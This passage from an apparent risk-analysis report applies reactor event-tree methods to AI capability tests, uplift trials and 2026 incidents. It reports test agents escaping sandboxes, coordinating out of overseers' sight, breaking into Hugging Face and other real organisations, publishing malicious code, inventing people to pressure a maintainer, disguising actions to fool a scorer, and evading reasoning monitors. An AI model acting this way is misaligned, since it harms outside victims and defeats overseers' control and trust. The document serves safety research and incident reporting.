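A dangerous-capability evaluation is a controlled experiment. Testers can repeat a task as often as their budget allows, switch a safeguard off, or give an AI model to one group of people and withhold it from another. By contrast, no one would repeatedly push a running reactor to the edge of core damage to find out how often the last barrier holds. Testers also have an exact count of attempts, which reactor analysts often have to estimate.

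A dangerous-capability test estimates the probability that someone succeeds at a step, given that they attempt it with the model, tools, computing budget, safeguards and target used in the test, among other conditions. In an event tree, this is the probability on one branch, or on several in a row. The NRC's formula for a fault found when no accident is under way also requires the number of attempts per year and the probability that the remaining barriers fail. Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a cybersecurity method that splits risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much loss a successful attack causes. A capability test covers part of the second factor.

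### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or short tasks with an answer key. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task) received the records up to each decision and had to choose the next step. Each answer was scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory actually decided. Five agents each tried every task once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8% of the criteria on average (95% interval, 34% to 48%).

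LabBench covers ordinary research, but benchmarks of dangerous knowledge pose the same problem for anyone drawing an event tree. The 40.8% score is an average of partial credit, not the probability of any event. A model might meet all the easy criteria and always miss the one that determines whether an experiment works.

Benchmark questions can also be tidier than the work they represent. Charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of daily laboratory work, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Researchers still don't know how closely any biology score tracks real ability. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces a long review of this gap, and UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity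 Risks* announces a grant for Turner and colleagues to study it.

### Full-task exercises

In a full-task exercise, the model has to do the whole job. The clearest examples are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model attacks. In a blog post of December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes Zero Energy, a corporate network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, never succeeded.

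If every run had the same independent chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs would put that chance above about 78% with 95% confidence. An analyst could reasonably set the branch probability for getting through this particular network close to 1.

The test conditions differed from those on a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The exercise therefore provides evidence for the attacker's branches but not for most of the defenders' branches. Thesis9 also reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. That cost will deter few attackers, but it doesn't show how many people would want to try.

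A cyber range can supply probabilities for several branches of an event tree. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, an earlier range from the institute, as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Each conditional probability is the share of runs that reach a milestone, out of those that reached the one before. The paper's data come from only five runs per model, though, so a single lucky run would move an estimate by 20 percentage points or more.

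### Uplift trials

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the most recent randomised trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with no instructions beyond safety training and a lesson in using AI models.

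Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). Subtracting the second rate from the first, as the NRC would for an equipment fault, gives minus 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about minus 10 to plus 7. The sample is too small to show whether the models made the dangerous step more or less likely.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

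A later study changed the explanation for the low success rate. One task required participants to choose DNA fragments and then assemble them. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 had asked for the right ones by the original count, but only 12 completed the task. Clumsy laboratory work therefore looked like the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded.

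An event tree for this task therefore needs two branches, one for choosing correctly and one for carrying out the work. The AI models in the trial often gave bad advice about the choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A score for a model released in late 2026 that uses the trial's 5.2% might therefore include a barrier that no longer exists.

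Trials without laboratory work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 people with a science background did longer computing tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that participants with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. CSIS cites another study, in which novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. An odds ratio overstates the change in the success rate when success is common. If 10% of people succeed without AI, 4.7 times the odds means that 34% succeed with it. If 50% succeed without AI, it means that 82% succeed with it.

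Both figures are consistent with the laboratory result, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are separate branches. Older planning exercises found no significant effect even on written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran with 15 teams, using models from the summer of 2023. The same paper proposes that a trial should set a minimum and a maximum for participants' education and experience, and should concern attacks with at least 100 casualties. Without such limits, nobody can tell which attackers or what size of catastrophe the result applies to.

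The comparison between groups can go wrong too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway, which would hide some of the uplift, and that people given AI may be more motivated, which would inflate it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's computers, and only four of the 76 people in that group reported any use. A more basic problem with small trials is that chance alone can produce a large difference. If the model made no difference and five people succeeded in a trial with ten per group, at least four of the five would be in the AI group about 15% of the time.

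### Tests of a model's tendency to misbehave

Some tests measure what a model does unprompted. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model's actions affected real people or organisations outside the test.

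Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the test as a simulation to study the behaviour without endangering anyone. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

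In an event tree, such a test estimates how often the initiating event occurs, because the model itself makes the attempt. But the 21% applies to runs in which testers asked a model to hack, gave it internet access and disabled its safeguards. Converting it into a yearly rate would require counting how often users run a model under similar conditions, which most users never do.

### No successes in 300 runs

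Many tests end without a single success, and it is tempting to put a zero on the branch. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 300 times out of 300. If the runs are independent and the true probability of success is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If p were higher than 1%, testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For more than a few dozen runs, the bound is about three divided by the number of runs.

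| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on success | Successes this allows in a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 12 | 22% | 220,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may well be zero, and 10,000 successes is only the upper limit consistent with the data. But a product with hundreds of millions of users could face a great many attempts, and 300 failures don't show whether a model is harmless or would help thousands of attackers through this step. Running the test three million times would settle the question, but at $50 a run, the price of the quickest attack on Zero Energy, that would cost $150 million.

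Bayesian updating gives a similar result. An analyst who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely, gets Beta(1, 301) after 300 failures. Its mean is 0.33%, or about 3,300 successes per million attempts. Almost all of that figure comes from the starting assumption and the number of runs, since the test produced no successes.

Even the 1% bound is usually too low, because runs are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. A model that lacks the knowledge a task needs will probably fail all ten attempts. If attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 30 independent results, and the bound would rise to 9.5%. If all 300 runs used a single task, the test would provide almost no evidence about other tasks.

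The runs also don't represent what attackers would do. Testers write their prompts in advance, while an attacker can keep changing a prompt until something works. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also share methods, so thousands of people can copy a prompt once someone finds that it works. A million real attempts might therefore produce no successes or several hundred thousand, even if the average is 10,000.

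### Results that are too low or too high

Testers underestimate a model when they do not elicit its best performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a model can do depends on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it. In LabBench, one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had knowledge they were failing to use. A determined attacker with some expertise might supply such a hint, though a novice might not know what to ask.

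The computing budget has a similar effect. In the five-run tests on The Last Ones, models could process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which they read and write), far more than a short test allows. A model that fails with a small budget may have stopped too soon. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers also now get far less time to study models before release. Short tests of reactor equipment can similarly miss faults.

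Easy targets produce the opposite error, a success rate that is probably too high for real targets. The AI Security Institute describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended company network, and even Zero Energy had no active defenders. Testers have good reasons to simplify targets, and CSIS argues that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce military systems or advanced laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, so the strength of real defences is also in doubt. A benchmark can also overstate ability if its answers were in the model's training data, which is why Reilly and colleagues used unpublished records.

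A saturated test, one that the best models always pass, can also mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, so it can't show which is the better attacker, and a far more capable successor would get the same score. Someone tracking the trend would see the risk appear to level off because the test could no longer measure an increase. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

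### Evaluation awareness

Unlike a diesel generator, which runs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it could be in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of an experiment but suspects it is being tested in 270 of them. If only the other 30 runs count as evidence, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 9.5% instead of 1%. This is the worst case, because the model might act the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and then all 300 runs would count.

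Deciding between the two requires measuring how much awareness changes behaviour, and such measurements are scarce. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators at the company examined the model's internal workings and, in 43% of the audit transcripts, linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

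A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well if it wants to pass, or worse if it decides that the people it is attacking are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their case is strong because Mythos 5 concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were not real, and in July they were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

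Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The probability of an initiating event has fallen if the cause is better training, but it may be unchanged if the cause is test awareness.

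### Tests closer to the feared outcome

One response to these problems is to build much harder tests. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could in principle run. In one example, a model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

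A model that can't answer basic questions about pathogens is unlikely to guide anyone through making one, so failing an easy test is reassuring. Passing reveals little, because the real task requires far more than answering questions. Once models pass the easy tests, the results neither reassure nor clearly indicate danger. A limit eval would be informative whether a model passed or failed. It would also help testers design cheaper tests, since they could look for abilities that a model must have to pass the limit eval.

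A full attempt is useful for an event tree because one result would cover several steps of the path. The result would also reflect how knowledge, planning and laboratory work depend on one another, which an analyst would need to know to multiply separate estimates for each.

The objections are mostly practical. Hong and colleagues' trial is about as close to a limit eval as any published biology study, and it needed an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. It was still too small to reliably detect a doubling in completion from 5% to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting that change. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by November researchers were finding that newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes that held participants back. Testers could reduce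 the delay by rerunning only the parts that depend on the model's advice, if they had measured the hands-on steps separately the first time.

Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit eval and still be unable to raise the risk in the real world. But because no harder practical test would remain, he argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the danger is real and adopt costly safeguards. Developers can apply this rule with a pass mark agreed in advance, without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

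## AI tests that reached real systems in 2026, and how such events are reported

Between January and July 2026, AI models taking security tests attacked computers of people who had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed these events between July and September. The disclosures give dates, a sequence of barriers and an outcome, the kind of information reactor analysts use.

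### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer), with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another.

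The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices both the notes and the access |
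| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the shared service; an alert goes off, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashes under the agents' traffic; staff discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
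| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | An alert goes off about activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents guessed it might hold material about their tasks. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which was published while the attacker was still unknown, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement.

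Several barriers failed in turn. The sandboxes did not isolate the agents from each other or from the internet. The June alert worked, but the staff who answered it let the test continue. The July repair closed the route responders knew about, but agents found another within two days. One OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know it existed or understand why it mattered.

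Other barriers were missing from the start. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but it did not monitor these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

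Defence and luck both helped limit the damage. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. An analyst could not count this stoppage as a barrier, because nobody knows whether it would happen again.

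The two companies' first statements differ on who noticed the activity. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered it internally. According to OpenAI's more detailed August report, the alert on 19 July concerned a separate break-in, in which agents had gained control of part of the company's own research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that the two companies were probably looking at the same attacker. The Decoder calculates that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

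### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The incidents were spread over six runs, the earliest from April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

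In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the package library's automatic security removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems. In a third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

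Anthropic did not notice the incidents until 24 July, when it found them by searching old transcripts. The two victims it had managed to contact by the end of the month had not detected the intrusions either. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed in its first search. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

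AISI's incident, part of which appeared earlier as an example of testing a model's tendency to misbehave, lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, all deliberately given internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped every run within an hour.

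No system built to monitor the models' behaviour raised the alarm at the time in any of these cases. Hugging Face, OpenAI and AISI relied on ordinary network security, and Anthropic relied on a later search. An attack that caused no unusual traffic would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

### Which events were near misses

Much of the 2026 record consists of small accidents rather than near misses.

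| Event | What stopped it | Outcome | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 May | Network controls | No internet access | Yes |
| OpenAI, 26 June to 5 July | Staff shut down the service | Crash of an internal service | For outsiders, apparently |
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security team, after most agents had stopped | Private code and data taken | No |
| Anthropic, four incidents | In one, the model itself; in the others, nothing that contained the harm in time | Break-ins at real organisations | No |
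| AISI, 25–28 July | A maintainer's refusal, then AISI's security team | Deceptive messages to real people, no known damage | Yes, narrowly |

The AISI case is the clearest near miss that reached the outside world. AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was therefore a barrier. An analyst using the NRC's failure memory approach would ask how often a maintainer in that position would have said yes.

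Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on which accident the analyst means. The Hugging Face intrusion was an accident if the feared outcome is a break-in at another company, but at most a precursor if it is the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage specified in SB 53. A list of AI near misses that did not name the accident would mix events that almost caused harm with events that were far from causing it.

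### Faulty tests or misbehaving models

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test set-up, describing its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) There was some reason to think so, because the models had been told they were offline and given no limits on where to look, and security tests often include realistic targets.

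The set-up was also at fault at OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agents for finding a way around a broken task. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

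The evidence that models knowingly acted against human wishes is strongest for OpenAI's models. METR found that the instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness in each target. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A few refused, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

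OpenAI first described the attack as a search for test answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers and expected the scorer to reject any answer found by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Anthropic changed its view as it learned more. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. The September assessment identifies those problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. Anthropic now regrets its early claims about what Claude believed, because it based them only on what Claude said it believed.

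The new view rests on experiments in which researchers restarted each model partway through its run and changed the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

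Both explanations are needed because they belong to different parts of an event tree. The model's decision to attack is the initiating event, and the sandbox is a barrier. At OpenAI, internet access was blocked and the models broke through. At Anthropic it was open by mistake, and at AISI it was open on purpose. Models attacked outsiders in all three cases, so a sandbox fault cannot fully explain the attacks. However, in every case someone had told the model to hack something and had switched off its filters, which limits what the incidents show about ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

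The remedy depends on whether the fault lay in the sandbox or the model. A better sandbox would fix the first, but a fault in the model would remain wherever the model was used. OpenAI acted on both possibilities. It rebuilt its test environment, ended all work with the research model on 25 July, and paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

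METR's investigation is the most detailed outside check on these events, but it falls well short of an audit. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the May and June events in training and the question of how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Three researchers spent six days on site. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and had AI agents read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have caught it.

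### From incidents to a rate

The 2026 disclosures offer several possible counts of events and of exposure:

| Source | Runs that attacked outsiders | Runs examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, July search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
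| OpenAI, July test | about 700 | tens of thousands | exact total withheld |

Anthropic's two searches concern almost the same events, but the rate from the second is nearly 3,000 times lower. The July search covered security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The September search added training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Both denominators are valid, but July's is suited to judging how dangerous security tests are, while September's gives a rate closer to the frequency across everything Anthropic runs internally.

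AISI and Anthropic also counted different kinds of events. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins and looked for others "of similar or worse severity". If AISI had counted only break-ins that did real damage, its total might have been zero.

AISI's figures are the most useful because they include the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outsiders in one of 35 runs. The other five models made no attacks in a combined 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%. The data therefore do not show that those five were safer than Sol, though Mythos 5 does stand out.

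OpenAI's total agent count would be the most informative, but it is missing. METR could say only that the company launched at least tens of thousands of agents, because OpenAI had removed some quantities to protect its intellectual property. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000.

Even with an exact total, it would be hard to say how many events to count, because the 700 agents did not decide independently. One agent started the main message board, about 1,200 found it, and the attack spread from there. If that first agent had solved its task, there might have been no attack or a much smaller one. Statistically, the July event may be closer to one event than to 700. The AISI runs were not independent either, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI catalogued 19 actions in ten runs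 and traced most of them to a single line of activity by one agent, so its count could be 19, ten or not much more than one.

This breaks the usual precursor formulas' assumption that events occur independently. A diesel generator failing in Ohio does not cause another to fail in Florida. But agents that share a message board, or find one another's files, can turn one rare discovery into hundreds of attacks within a day.

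### How looking harder raises the count

Better monitoring can raise the number of recorded attacks even as the risk falls. Suppose a developer makes 100,000 test runs in a year and one in 20,000 leads to an attack on outsiders. If monitoring catches 20% of the five attacks, the developer records one. The next year it makes the same number of runs, but better sandboxes halve the true attack rate and better monitoring catches 80% of attacks. Two or three attacks happen, and the developer records about two, twice as many as the year before.

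OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July 2026, Anthropic started its search two days later, and AISI's alert followed on 28 July. The incidents go back as far as January, though the disclosure dates make them look like a sudden outbreak. AISI's alert was independent of the others, but Anthropic would probably not have found its incidents that month without OpenAI's disclosure. More may emerge, since AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

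Repeating a search is one way to estimate how much the first one missed. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its much larger second search found the same three plus the one from January. Based on these few incidents, the first search caught about three-quarters of the total. That estimate is probably too high, because both searches relied on AI models to read the transcripts and could have missed the same incidents. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

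The number of runs can distort the count in the other direction. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July. A drop in incidents in August would not be evidence of a change in the models, because far fewer of them were being tested.

Incentives also affect what gets reported. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability, which give a company a reason to keep quiet. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement while drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. Companies may also be tempted to publicise incidents that make their models look capable and leave out the embarrassing ones. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the July event was a publicity stunt to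 show off the models' power, though the long delays in detection and the cost of the training pause make that hard to believe.

### What developers have to report

AI developers face much narrower reporting duties than reactor operators.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. A developer must report any of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. Only the fourth could cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

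The Hugging Face attack might fall into the fourth category. ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to elicit deception, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained actions agents had disguised. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the examples METR saw were small experiments. Someone would also have to judge that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's incidents probably fall outside the definition, because Claude did not try to hide what it had done. AISI's incident probably does too, because the agent deceived strangers and not its developer.

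The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July event would have fit this definition well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report, but its duties do not begin until 2027.

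The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is stronger on cyberattacks. Developers that sign it commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to qualify, at least through the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. A research model that a company never intends to sell is less clearly covered, because the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before release. A developer reporting a serious incident should include any related pattern, such as data on near misses, but a near miss by itself does not require a report.

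| Scheme | Near misses | Internal tests | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC event reports | Yes | Yes | Operating time is known for every reactor |
| SB 53 | One narrow category | Yes, with an exception for tests of deception | Not required |
| RAISE Act as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Only alongside a serious incident | Unclear for models never released | Not required |
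| OpenAI's 2026 reports | Yes, as background to the attack | Yes | Withheld |
| Anthropic's and AISI's 2026 reports | AISI yes; Anthropic only break-ins | Yes | Published |

OpenAI's August report voluntarily disclosed the failed attempt of 8 May and the mishandled alert of 27 June, neither of which SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report. But the public learned of them only because a later event did harm. Reactor analysts would have had a report of an alert like the one in June without waiting for a break-in. OpenAI's report was also slow to appear, arriving five weeks after the first disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without saying when it would be published.

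OpenAI is writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised contact between agents. Under those rules, staff would report near misses internally, but OpenAI has not said it will publish the totals. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

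### Proposals for near-miss registers

Kris Shrishak argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 for an AI near-miss system modelled on aviation's confidential reports. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed combining compulsory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. A compulsory scheme would be more useful for calculating a rate, since voluntary counts would have the same weakness here as in aviation.

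METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, which goes further than its work at OpenAI, runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These investigations could supply the detail an event tree needs, such as which barriers were present and how each one failed, but they are too expensive for every minor event. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, in six days on the Hugging Face case alone.

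Register entries would need to take less work to produce, and the 2026 cases suggest what they should include. Each entry should give the number of runs of the same test, by model, as AISI's report does for the two models that misbehaved. It should also record how the developer found the event and how long that took, so that analysts can distinguish better detection from greater danger. Developers should also log searches that found nothing. Anthropic's check of 481 million transcripts is valuable evidence about how common such break-ins are, but a register limited to incidents would exclude it.

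There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations Claude had attacked, and a full description of a successful attack could help other attackers. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only the counts and the number of runs.

The developer's own staff would probably be the first to benefit. By 27 June, two groups at OpenAI had separately seen agents using the message board. If both had filed an entry in the same register, the leaders who approved the restart on 7 July could have read both entries.

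## Expert estimates that turn test results into risk figures

A test can show that an AI model breaks into a simulated network, and an incident report can show which safeguards failed, but neither shows how many people will try to cause mass harm next year or how well an untested safeguard will work. Several research groups have estimated these quantities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Some groups ask about each step on the path to harm and combine the answers themselves, while others ask directly for the overall probability of harm. Their figures are the closest existing equivalent to an AI precursor score.

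### Estimating each step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method that they developed on cyberattacks:

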